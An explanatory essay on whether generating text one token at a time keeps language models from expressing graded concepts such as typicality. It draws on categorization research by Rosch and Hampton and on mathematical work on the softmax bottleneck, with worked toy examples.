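# Whether next-token prediction limits language models' ability to produce weighted, graded concepts

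## Graded concepts, and how a language model writes

Human concepts are graded, which means that their members, features or application come in degrees. Most English speakers consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and when they describe birds they mention wings and flight well before migration. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some argue that a system that has to choose one discrete token after another must lose the degrees in any concept it handles. Others reply that this loss affects only the output, because the model internally uses long lists of numbers that can represent many features at once, each with its own strength.

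The dispute is hard to settle because "degree" and "next-token prediction" can each mean several things. Psychologists have spent fifty years distinguishing the kinds of degree, so their work is the place to start.

### From definitions to ratings

Categorization involves treating different things as the same (Lupyan 2026, *Categorization*). The oldest account of how people do this, which psychologists call the classical view, is that they have definitions. On this view, a concept is a set of features, each necessary for membership and all together sufficient. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton 2024) gives the example of receiving stolen goods, as a judge explained it to a London jury on which Hampton sat. The accused must have possessed the property, someone must have stolen it beforehand, and the accused must have known that. The jury convicts only if all three conditions hold, and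 the definition doesn't allow for degrees of guilt. The classical view also assumes that one summary description covers the whole class (Smith and Medin 1981), so the concept of bird would contain no separate entries for robins, chickens or a particular pet canary.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, observed that most traditions of thought had treated category membership as "a digital, all-or-none phenomenon". They favoured the idea that some natural categories are analog, with clear cases at the centre and poorer examples further out. Part of the evidence came from Rosch's *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), in which 209 students rated how well 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including bird, fruit and furniture, fitted their idea of the category. The scale ran from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. In the instructions, Rosch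 explained the task by comparison with colour. Some reds are redder than others, and in the same way a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, even for someone who would rather own the Pekinese. When Rosch split the raters at random into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher.

Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise with 840 words and fifty raters per category. Average ratings for birds ran from dove (2.04) and robin (2.16) through owl (3.40) to chicken (4.32) and vulture (4.74). Raters disagreed a fair amount, with a standard deviation of 1.39 for robin, and the new bird ratings correlated with Rosch's at only .71, against .94 for clothing. The average ratings therefore put birds in a reliable order, but a less consistent one than Rosch's split-half figures suggest.

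To find out where the ordering comes from, Rosch and Mervis had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories such as fruit and vehicle. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. An attribute that eighteen of the twenty fruits share adds 18 to each of their scores, and one that only the coconut has adds 1 to the coconut's score. Items with high scores tended to be the ones that other people had rated as typical. Four of the categories had exactly one attribute common to all twenty items, and two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. Rosch and Mervis also computed a version with the logarithms of the weights, because going from 18 items to 19 might not matter as much to people as going from one to two.

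### Typicality and membership

Rosch's scale was ambiguous because, according to the instructions, a 7 could mean either that an item fitted the category very poorly or that it wasn't a member at all. These need separating because a penguin, for example, is an untypical bird but still fully a bird. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, writes M for degree of membership, which runs from 0 to 1, and T for typicality. M is 1 for both the robin and the penguin, but T is higher for the robin.

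Differences in typicality therefore can't show, on their own, that a category has blurred edges. *Concepts as Prototypes* (Hampton, 2006) reviews work in which people rated the typicality of odd numbers as readily as that of fruit, though nobody thinks 7 is odd to a greater degree than 447. Evidence about a category's edges has to come from asking people which items belong to it.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty students to decide, yes or no, whether an item belonged to a category, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit. The students judged every pair again in a second session. They consistently agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers. Hampton notes that people changed their minds about items like these as much as 25% of the time. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that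 natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and non-members.

Hampton warns against reading degrees of membership directly from such data. If 60% of a sample call chess a sport, chess is not necessarily a sport to degree 0.6. Sixty people in a hundred may be convinced that it is a sport and the other forty convinced that it isn't, or all hundred may be unsure. The retests suggest a mixture, since people did change their answers on borderline items, but they differed less from their own earlier answers than from one another.

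How typicality and membership relate is a further question, and a contested one. The psychologists Osherson and Smith argued that they must come from different mental processes, partly because typicality has no ceiling (a bully can always become a more typical bully) whereas membership stops at 1. Hampton replies that the inference fails. Take any number x. The quantity eˣ grows without limit as x grows, while eˣ/(1 + eˣ) never leaves the range between 0 and 1, yet x alone fixes both. In his threshold model the shared quantity is S, the similarity between an item and the concept. Typicality rises with S all the way up. Membership stays at 0 until S reaches a lower bound L, climbs through a borderline region, and stays at 1 once S has passed an upper bound H. One formula he offers for the climb is:

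- in the lower half of the region, M = 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]²
- in the upper half, M = 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]²

Suppose L is 4 and H is 6 on a ten-point scale. An item at 4.5 then has a membership of 0.125, an item at 5 has 0.5, and an item at 5.5 has 0.875. If the robin sits at 9 and the penguin at 6.5, both have a membership of 1 even though their typicality differs.

The model fits real ratings well. Hampton plotted the share of yes answers in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data against average typicality for 482 items in 17 categories, and the points lay close to such an S-shaped curve. The exceptions are mostly animals and plants. People rate whales as more typical of fish than their membership judgments would predict, and seahorses as less typical. Hampton explains this by saying that people defer to biology when judging membership but use resemblance when judging typicality. A single scale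 therefore seems incomplete for fish, though about right for furniture.

### Four senses of weight

Someone who says that concepts carry weights, or that a language model loses them, could mean any of four kinds of weight. The term "conceptual weight" covers all four, and the concept of bird has all of them.

Degree of membership or typicality is a property of items. A robin is a better example of a bird than a vulture (2.16 versus 4.74 on a scale where lower scores mean better examples), though both are fully birds.

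Some features matter more than others to people's idea of what birds are like. Hampton remarks that people who describe birds commonly begin with wings and flying and mention feathers later, although feathers are the feature that all birds and only birds have. The importance people give a feature therefore differs from its usefulness in a definition. It also varies over time. When Hampton and a student had people rank the features of several categories twice, a week apart, the median correlation between the two rankings was .77. These weights also affect typicality. Raters who considered the goose a good example of a bird tended to think the same of the turkey, and less so of the pelican. We would expect this pattern if people differ in how much weight they give each feature, because those differences would affect their ratings of similar birds in similar ways.

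Salience in context is how strongly a passage evokes a concept. "The crane lifted its head from the reeds" makes the concept "bird" salient, and "the crane lifted the girder" doesn't. This difference in salience doesn't change how typical any bird is.

Degree of belief is confidence about a fact. A walker at dusk sees something flit out of a hedge and thinks it 70% likely to be a bird and 30% likely to be a bat, though the animal is wholly one or the other. Vagueness is easy to mistake for this kind of uncertainty, but people can partly tell them apart. Hampton let participants mark items as "intermediate" members of a category and asked them why. The most common reason, at 31%, was that the answer depends on how broadly one takes the category. Another 25% of the reasons were that the participant didn't know enough about the item. Learning more about bookends would help someone who doesn't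 know enough about them, but it wouldn't settle how broadly to take "furniture".

The four can differ even in ordinary cases. In a zoo's leaflet about its penguins, the concept of bird may be highly salient and the reader quite certain that penguins are birds, even though a penguin is a poor example of a bird. A report that a model "gives bird a weight of 0.7" can't be interpreted unless it specifies which of the four the weight measures.

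### One step of generation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers repeatedly revises a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text. A toy model is enough to show one step. Its vocabulary has four words, "birds", "fly", "sing" and "swim", and each of its vectors has two numbers. Real models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and vectors of thousands of numbers.

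Suppose the text so far is the single word "birds", which is one token. The model looks up the token's embedding, a vector fixed during training, which here is (1.2, 0.3). Each layer then adds another vector to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text, though in this example there are none. The rest of the layer uses only the vector at the current position. If one layer adds (0.5, 0.2) and the next adds (0.3, 0.5), the result is (2.0, 1.0).

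A hidden state is the model's vector at a given position and layer. A feature is a property that the model represents internally. Because the entries of a hidden state vary continuously, up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the model can represent a feature strongly or weakly. Large models appear to store more features in a hidden state than it has entries, which researchers call superposition.

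The model uses its output matrix to turn the two numbers in the hidden state into scores for the four words. The matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, the model multiplies the token's row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the row for "fly" is (0.5, 1.0), its score is 0.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 2. If the rows for "sing", "swim" and "birds" are (1.0, −1.0), (−0.5, 1.0) and (−1.0, 1.0), their scores are 1, 0 and −1.

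Scores can be negative and don't add up to a fixed total. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of token i is e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), where sᵢ is that token's score.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fly | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
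| sing | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| swim | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| birds | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The last column is the next-token distribution. Every token gets some probability, even "birds", which would produce the unlikely phrase "birds birds". The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to all four scores would not change them. "Fly" is e times as probable as "sing" because its score is one higher. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores x and 0, softmax would give the first token a probability of eˣ/(1 + eˣ), the same bounded function that Hampton gave alongside eˣ in his reply to Osherson and Smith.

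The 0.64 is the probability that the word "fly" comes next in a text. That probability depends on what birds do, but also on what writers bother to mention, so "birds breathe" is rare in print even though all birds breathe. None of the four senses of conceptual weight is simply a next-token probability, although any of them might influence one.

Finally, the program picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Many systems also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy scores double to 4, 2, 0 and −2, and the probability of "fly" rises from 0.64 to 0.86.

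If the program picks "fly", it appends the word to the text, which now reads "birds fly", and repeats the step. The input at the new position is the embedding of "fly", which is the same whether "fly" had a probability of 0.64 or 0.99. The layers at that position can still use attention to draw on the hidden states at "birds".

### Three things under one name

"Next-token prediction" can refer to the architecture, the training objective or the rule for choosing a token, and the argument that models flatten concepts changes depending on which is meant.

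The architecture is the network, which uses embeddings, layers, an output matrix and softmax to turn a text into a next-token distribution, but does not pick a word from it. The model's parameters are the numbers that fill these parts.

The training objective is the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. In the main phase, training runs through a huge body of existing text and, at each position, computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With the toy probabilities, this value is 0.44 when the text continues "birds fly" and 1.44 when it continues "birds sing". Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding whole answers, which changes the objective but can leave the architecture unchanged.

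The choice rule is greedy decoding, sampling or some variant. It picks a token after the network has computed the probabilities, and a programmer can change it in a line of code without retraining the network.

A limit is structural if it comes from the architecture and so holds for every setting of the parameters. A limit that comes from the training objective, by contrast, could change with different training. Suppose a model always follows "birds" with "fly". If the program decodes greedily, the toy model will do this every time, and switching to sampling will produce "sing" in about 24 runs out of 100. If the training text hardly ever had "sing" after "birds", its probability will be close to zero, so sampling won't help much, but different text would. The architecture would be the cause only if no choice of parameters could give "sing" the right probability, and the toy model's parameters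 already do.

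## The argument that writing token by token flattens concepts

People who think that language models flatten concepts blame different parts of the process. Some blame the choice of a single token, others blame the training objective, and a few doubt that the network contains anything graded in the first place. No single author makes the whole case, but the parts combine into an argument with five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

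1. At each step the model outputs one symbol, with no weight attached.
2. The model therefore holds no weighted concepts.
3. If it does hold them, choosing a token discards the weights.
4. Training on single correct tokens gives the model no reason to learn degrees.
5. So the text cannot express them.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a robin is a bird, then whether a penguin is, and it answers "yes" both times. Because both answers are the same token, they don't show whether the model internally represents the robin as a better example of a bird.

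### How the premises fit together

The argument's weakest step is inferring that a model lacks weighted concepts because its output is unweighted. An old-fashioned thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, but the metal strip inside it bends gradually as the room warms. The inference also fails for people. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students answered yes or no, and Rosch's raters gave a number from 1 to 7, yet psychologists treat those answers as evidence of graded concepts.

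The argument doesn't need premise 2, though, and is stronger without it. A model's hidden states could represent the robin as a very typical bird and the penguin as an untypical one, and the model could still answer "yes" when asked whether each is a bird. The reader would learn nothing about typicality from those answers. So even perfect evidence of graded hidden states would leave open whether choosing a token discards the degrees, whether training encourages them and whether the text can express them.

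Those questions can have different answers. "A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin" expresses a difference of degree using only unweighted words, so a whole sentence may convey what no single token does. Training could also teach a model fine differences of degree that are lost when it chooses a token. The premises aren't fully independent, however. If a model turns out to represent degrees that resemble human ones, it probably learned them by predicting tokens, since that made up most of its training. That would count against premise 4 without quite refuting it.

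*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) separates generation from training in a similar way. A model takes its own earlier output as input during generation, whereas in training it takes the real preceding text and learns to predict the token that came next, a method called teacher forcing. The paper is about planning, but the distinction also matters here because premise 3 concerns generation and premise 4 concerns training.

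### Where the premises come from

The idea that language is a string of single symbols is much older than computers. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished a word's signifier, roughly its sound as people hear it in their heads, from its signified, the concept it stands for. In *Course in General Linguistics* (first published in 1916), he held that the signifier unfolds in time and therefore has only one dimension: "it is a line". He contrasted speech with ships' signals, which can show several things at once. He called it an illusion that stressing a syllable puts two meaningful elements at the same point, because the syllable and its stress form a single act of speech. This view is close to premise 1, since it leaves no second channel for conveying a weight alongside a word.

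Saussure claimed only that signifiers are linear, not that concepts are. He was also describing human language, in which people discuss degrees all the time. If producing one symbol after another were enough to flatten concepts, human speech would flatten them too. Anyone who uses linearity against language models therefore has to point to a relevant difference between models and people.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives a modern, quantitative version of the argument. It argues that discrete tokens have reached "a fundamental limit" because a vocabulary of 32,000 to 256,000 entries allows each token to carry only about 15 to 18 bits (a bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer). This objection concerns the many steps needed to generate long texts, and it doesn't apply well to graded concepts. Picking one point on Rosch's seven-point scale takes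 less than 3 bits, so a single token can easily carry a typicality rating.

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the worry about lost degrees. It describes token embeddings as "fixed points in the semantic space" and objects that sampling one token collapses the next-token distribution and commits the model to one path. It also suggests that working in discrete tokens may restrict models' ability to represent abstract concepts, which resembles premise 2. But its remedy is to feed back a soft token, a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings, and this makes sense only if the model already has something graded worth keeping. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found, however, that models process such mixtures much as they process the single most likely token. The weights in the mixture are also next-token probabilities, not conceptual weights.

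A stronger claim is that nothing inside the model lasts from one token to the next. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post defending language models, states that a model has no hidden "mind state" and that any concepts exist only within the computation and "are cleared at each step". This matters less than it sounds, because the next step starts from the same earlier text plus one token. The model therefore recomputes the same hidden states for the earlier text, including any degrees they encode.

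That post answers Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he announced his departure in November 2025. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) declared that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". "Autoregressive" means that each output becomes part of the next input. He argues that if every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.01, a 200-token answer would be correct about 13% of the time. LeCun thinks this can't be fixed "without a major redesign". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he made the same case at New York University in September 2025, using a slide that noted that the calculation assumes errors are independent.

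Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate e is the same at every position, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from a mistake. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 0.1 at each token. With e still at 0.01, the chance of being on track settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling towards zero. Such recovery is realistic when, for example, a proof checker rejects a step and the model tries another.

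Even if LeCun's formula were right, it would be about errors, and a model can correctly say that a penguin is a bird while still flattening the concept. But the formula and the argument about concepts are both directed at the same feature of these models. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) traces the objection to the way they generate text one token at a time, committing to each token as they go, and premise 3 attributes the flattening to the same commitment.

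LeCun's other complaint, that predicting discrete tokens can't capture a continuous world, is mainly about video. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" in language. A model can't predict exactly which word comes next, but it can give a probability to each of a finite number of words. Nobody knows how to do the same for all possible video frames. Premise 1 is therefore true only of the token that the program picks, not of the next-token distribution.

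LeCun also co-authored the work closest to premise 2, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which compared embeddings from more than 40 models with the classic data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg. The embeddings reproduced the boundaries between categories fairly well but typicality poorly, which Shani and colleagues attribute to models compressing information more aggressively than people do. A poor match with human typicality is a much weaker finding than an absence of degrees. Some models that read the words on both sides of a gap also matched human categories better than far larger models that write from left to right. This could be cited against next-token prediction, but the two groups of models differ in other ways too.

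A more philosophical objection to the training objective circulates in online discussions of AI. Large causes shape small events, as when a drought leads to failed harvests, more expensive bread and eventually newspaper stories. Autoregressive training instead treats earlier words as determining later ones. On this view, a model trained on the stories picks up scattered traces of the drought but never forms a compact concept of it. That may be a reason to expect incomplete concepts, but it gives little reason to expect ungraded ones, because a pattern spread over many numbers can still be strong or weak. Some developers are already trying other objectives, and *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to predict vectors that each summarize several tokens.

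### The opposing view

Eric Drexler thinks the focus on tokens has badly misled people about how language models work. In *LLMs and Beyond*, Drexler (2025) emphasizes "latent space", the space of possible hidden states. He writes that researchers can use sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split a hidden state into features) to resolve each hidden state into "dozens of distinct, weighted semantic components" out of millions that the model has learned. If he is right, premise 2 is false.

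Drexler also disputes the idea that training gives a model no reason to learn degrees. He argues that what people write depends on what they understand and intend, so a model can predict their writing better if it represents that thinking. But he agrees that the components turn back into tokens at the output layer, which is where critics such as Zhang and colleagues locate the loss, so he and they could both be right.

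In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander (2026) objects to inferring what a system is from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing arithmetic is thinking about neither. Alexander argues that training to predict tokens similarly shaped the network without dictating the form of its internal calculations. He adds that human brains seem to learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, so if this kind of training ruled out real thought, it would rule it out in humans too. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, made a similar comparison with evolution in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported.

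An analogy can't show that graded concepts are present, but Alexander also gives an example from inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The output is discrete, since the next token either is a line break or isn't, but internally the model tracks the number of characters in the line as a position along a curve in six dimensions. The model uses a quantity that rises step by step to produce an all-or-nothing output, which is a direct counterexample to the inference from premise 1 to premise 2.

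However, the length of a line is not a graded concept in the psychologists' sense. The model also doesn't use one feature that grows with the count. Alexander, who warns that his understanding is rough, says this is partly because models can't manipulate a feature's value finely enough. If that is true more generally, a single feature might distinguish a robin from a penguin but not a robin from a dove.

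### What would count as a structural limit

A structural limit has to hold for every setting of a model's parameters, so a single model that does the supposedly impossible thing refutes it. Failures don't establish the limit, even across many models, because the models may all have learned the same habit from similar training. Establishing it requires a derivation from the architecture, using assumptions that real systems meet. LeCun's formula has the right form, but it assumes that a system can't recover from its errors, which has to be tested empirically.

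Premise 4 can't describe a structural limit, because it concerns training. Premise 1 is true of ordinary text by design, and a developer could change that by displaying a probability beside each word. Part of premise 3 is structural, since no choice of parameters can make a token's embedding reflect how probable the token was. But this loss matters only if later steps can't recover the degree from elsewhere, such as the hidden states at earlier positions.

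Premise 5 is easy to refute if taken literally. A model could memorize and print Uyeda and Mandler's norms, and that text would express degrees. But it wouldn't show that the model has a graded concept of a bird, since a printed copy of the norms expresses the same degrees without having any concept. A better test is whether the degrees in the text follow the degrees inside the model.

| Premise | Finding that would refute it |
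| --- | --- |
| 1. One unweighted symbol per step | A system whose output includes a weight for each token |
| 2. No weighted concepts | An internal value that rises with, say, typicality, and that alters the model's answers when researchers alter it |
| 3. Choosing a token discards the weights | Evidence that later steps still use the degree after the program has picked a token |
| 4. No reason to learn degrees | A proof or experiment showing that models predict tokens better when they track degrees |
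| 5. The text cannot express them | Text from which a reader can recover the model's internal degrees |

Some of these findings could come from mathematics alone. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimizing next-token loss can produce a model whose output is indistinguishable from its training text, even to a test that examines many tokens at once, because any test that could tell them apart would also reveal a way to reduce the loss further. So if human writers express degrees over the length of a sentence, such a model must do so about as often, as far as such tests can detect. The theorem concerns only output, so a model could satisfy it even if its hidden states don't represent typicality the way people do.

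## What the output layer can and cannot express

Premise 1, that a model outputs one symbol with no weight attached, is true of the token the program picks but not of the next-token distribution, which is graded because it gives each possible token a probability. Only a weaker form of the premise can hold, and only if these probabilities are the wrong kind of degree or the output layer can't produce some patterns of them.

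### Probability and typicality

When a model is given the text "The bird in the picture is a", it assigns probabilities to "robin", "dove" and "chicken" as the next word. These probabilities are not typicality ratings, although they resemble them.

The probabilities in a next-token distribution must add up to 1, so every further candidate takes its share from the others, and even synonyms split a share between them. In contrast, Uyeda and Mandler's raters put dove and robin almost level at the top as examples of birds, and adding ten more songbirds to the list would have given them no reason to lower either rating. Probability also reflects what writers choose to mention, and they mention chicken often, though it is a poor example of a bird.

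The way a tokenizer splits words also affects the probability of each token. If "un" is a token, it collects the probability of every word split after it, whereas a word stored whole has only its own. The post *shorter tokens are more likely* alters a tokenizer to produce this effect.

Asking a yes-or-no question avoids some of these problems, but Hampton's warning about samples of people still applies. A probability of 0.6 for "yes" after "Is chess a sport?" doesn't mean that chess is a sport to degree 0.6.

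### Left-to-right order excludes nothing

It might seem that a system that writes from left to right can produce only texts of a certain kind, such as those in which each word follows naturally from the ones before. A short piece of probability theory, the chain rule, shows otherwise. Imagine a language with only three possible texts:

| Text | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| robins fly | 0.5 |
| robins sing | 0.2 |
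| penguins swim | 0.3 |

A text begins with "robins" with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Of the texts that begin this way, a fraction 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, continue with "fly". A model that writes "robins" with probability 0.7 and then "fly" with probability 0.5/0.7 therefore produces "robins fly" with probability 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5, as in the table.

For a text of n tokens, the rule is:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

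Each factor is the probability that a text begins with the first i tokens, divided by the probability that it begins with the first i − 1. When the factors are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the whole text. The last token marks the end of the text and so distinguishes "robins fly" from longer texts that start with the same words.

The derivation assumes nothing about how the texts were written. Even if a novelist decides on the last line first and works backwards, the finished novels still have a distribution, and that distribution has next-token probabilities. Likewise, if people write a graded statement such as "a penguin is a bird, though hardly a typical one" with a certain frequency, some sequence of next-token distributions reproduces that frequency exactly.

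Real models could still fail to follow the rule for two reasons. The output layer may be unable to produce the next-token distribution that the rule requires at each step. Even if it can, working out the right probabilities may take too much computation.

### The softmax bottleneck

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), Yang, Dai and colleagues identified the main restriction on the output layer. They studied recurrent networks, an older design, but transformers end in the same kind of layer.

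A model's scores can be arranged in a table with one row for each context (each possible preceding text) and one column for each token. If hidden states have d numbers, each score is h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_dw_d, where the h's come from the context and the w's from the token's row in the output matrix. Every row of the table is therefore a weighted sum of the same d lists, one for each entry of the hidden state. In mathematical terms, the table has rank at most d.

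A token's log-probability is its score minus a quantity that is the same for every token in that context. Subtracting a constant from each row of the score table can raise its rank by at most 1, so the table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1, whatever the parameters. If the true table for a language has a higher rank, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

The toy model gives an example of such a failure. Its output rows for "fly", "swim" and "birds" are (0.5, 1.0), (−0.5, 1.0) and (−1.0, 1.0). The points lie on a straight line with "swim" between the other two, so the score of "swim" is always one third of the score of "fly" plus two thirds of the score of "birds". A weighted average can't exceed both of the numbers being averaged, so no hidden state can make "swim" the single most probable word, even after "penguins".

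Moving the points would let "swim" come out on top, but with only two numbers per hidden state, some other ordering of the four words would then be impossible, so this is a structural limit in the strict sense. The four words can be pictured as points on a sheet of paper. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, that word can never come out on top. Otherwise the points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. The crossing point is a weighted average of the two words at the ends of each diagonal, so the two words on one diagonal can't both outscore the two words on the other.

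Yang and colleagues suspected that the bottleneck affects real language. The models of the time had hidden states of a few hundred numbers and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words. What follows a word like "north" also depends heavily on whether the text is about international politics or American history. They doubted that a few hundred basic meanings, added together in different proportions, could cover everything people say. They couldn't prove that language has a high rank, because nobody knows its true distribution.

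"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" proposed a mixture of softmaxes, in which the model computes several next-token distributions from several vectors and takes a weighted average of the probabilities. (A soft token instead mixes input embeddings.) The averaging has to come after softmax, because averaging the vectors first would produce a single vector, with the same restriction on rank. On Penn Treebank, a standard set of news text, the mixture lowered a leading model's perplexity (e raised to the average next-token loss, so lower is better) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

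### A word caught between two others

Chang and McCallum (2022) show in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that the bottleneck affects distributions in which two quite different words should both be likely and a third word's embedding lies between theirs.

Suppose the output row for "maybe" lies midway between the rows for "yes" and "no". Its score is then always the average of their scores. If writers split evenly between "yes" and "no" on whether chess is a sport, the model needs equal scores for those two words, but then "maybe" gets the same score. If all other tokens have negligible probability, each of the three words gets a probability of about one third. If the writers instead split 60 to 40 in favor of "yes", a model that keeps that ratio gives about 40% to "yes", 33% to "maybe" and 27% to "no". Anyone who read these probabilities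 as shares of opinion would wrongly conclude that about a third of the writers were undecided.

In Chang and McCallum's example, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, then decides on one of them. Either "woman" or "king" could complete the sentence. The output rows of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. When they do, the scores of "king" and "woman" add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man", so "king" and "woman" can't both score higher than the other two words.

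In real models the parallelogram is only approximate, so the two totals can differ slightly. In Chang and McCallum's numerical example, the mismatch has a length below 0.01 and hidden states have a length of at most 20, so the totals can differ by at most 0.2. On average, then, "king" and "woman" can be only about 1.1 times as probable as "queen" and "man".

To test whether this worsens predictions in practice, they trained GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences that mention two related words and leave open which comes last. The word pairs in the test had not appeared in training. For pairs at opposite corners of a parallelogram, the ordinary output layer reached a validation perplexity of 2.30, compared with 1.75 for a mixture of three softmaxes. For neighbouring corners the gap was smaller, 2.11 against 1.87. Given a prompt about visiting Paris and Germany and loving one of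 the places more, the ordinary layer gave Paris a probability of 89%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%. Their improved mixture gave Paris 54% and Germany 39%.

These tests probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Chang and McCallum froze the output matrix during this training to keep the models from memorizing the training pairs, but this also kept training from moving the words out of the parallelogram. On ordinary web text, their improved mixture lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity only from 18.72 to 18.29. About a tenth of the contexts in that text had more than one peak by their measure, and the gain in those contexts was roughly three times the gain elsewhere.

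### How much the bottleneck matters now

Chang and McCallum concluded that a larger hidden state might not solve the problem, because a parallelogram remains one in any number of dimensions. They also found that larger models did not clearly have fewer near-parallelograms or similar alignments. But the positions of the words are themselves parameters, so premise 1 depends on whether some arrangement of the words avoids the problem. Recent mathematics shows that one does.

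*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two numbers per hidden state are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary. For example, if all the tokens are placed on a circle, a hidden state that points at one token gives it the highest score, and lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability arbitrarily close to 1. With its tokens arranged this way, even the toy model could make "swim" the most likely token.

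Splitting probability among several likely tokens requires more numbers in the hidden state. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that 2k numbers are enough for every equal split among k tokens. The proof places the tokens at the corners of a many-dimensional solid in which any k corners lie on a common face. Some direction then gives those k tokens equal scores, higher than all the rest, and a hidden state of large enough magnitude in that direction makes the other tokens' probabilities negligible. By this construction, two tokens take four numbers, while the toy model has two. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers allows equal splits among any 2,048 tokens. Real networks only approximate the ideal hidden states, and allowing for small errors raises the number required, though it stays roughly proportional to k.

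Equal splits are a special case, but *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) reports a similar result for unequal probabilities. Even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the top tokens. The post *neural networks learn bloom filters* gives a small demonstration that training can find solutions of this kind. A tiny network learned to output distributions concentrated on a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its hidden state. So the bottleneck mostly restricts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. The limit Chang and McCallum found holds for a given output matrix, but it is not inherent in the architecture of models of current size.

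Language may still need so many independent patterns that the bottleneck makes predictions much worse. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested this on about 84,000 strings from the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. Izzo counted which tokens followed each string and fitted a table of scores to those frequencies. The only constraint was a maximum rank of 2,560, the hidden size of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fitted table came far closer to the real frequencies than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters, so the output layer could have expressed much better predictions than the models made. Izzo notes that training involves about 300 billion predictions, so 84,000 strings may be easier to fit.

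Izzo also found that the models did badly on common contexts with many possible continuations, and Zucchet and colleagues offer an explanation. By their analysis, the number of contexts an output layer can store is proportional to 1/k when each has k equally likely continuations. In small transformers trained on text with known probabilities, predictions got worse as the number of continuations grew, mainly because the models gave some probability to tokens that should have had none. A larger hidden state helped when there were many continuations but made almost no difference when only one token could follow. They saw the same pattern when they compared OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, with the 13-billion-parameter version, though that comparison treats the larger model's predictions as the true probabilities.

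Broad distributions are therefore harder to learn, which doesn't mean that the output layer can't express them. Godey and Artzi trace some of this difficulty to the output layer itself. During training, the gradient, which specifies how each token's score should change, passes back through the output matrix to a hidden state that has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. They found that 95–99% of the gradient's size is lost in this step. They also trained eight models of about two billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million training tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion.

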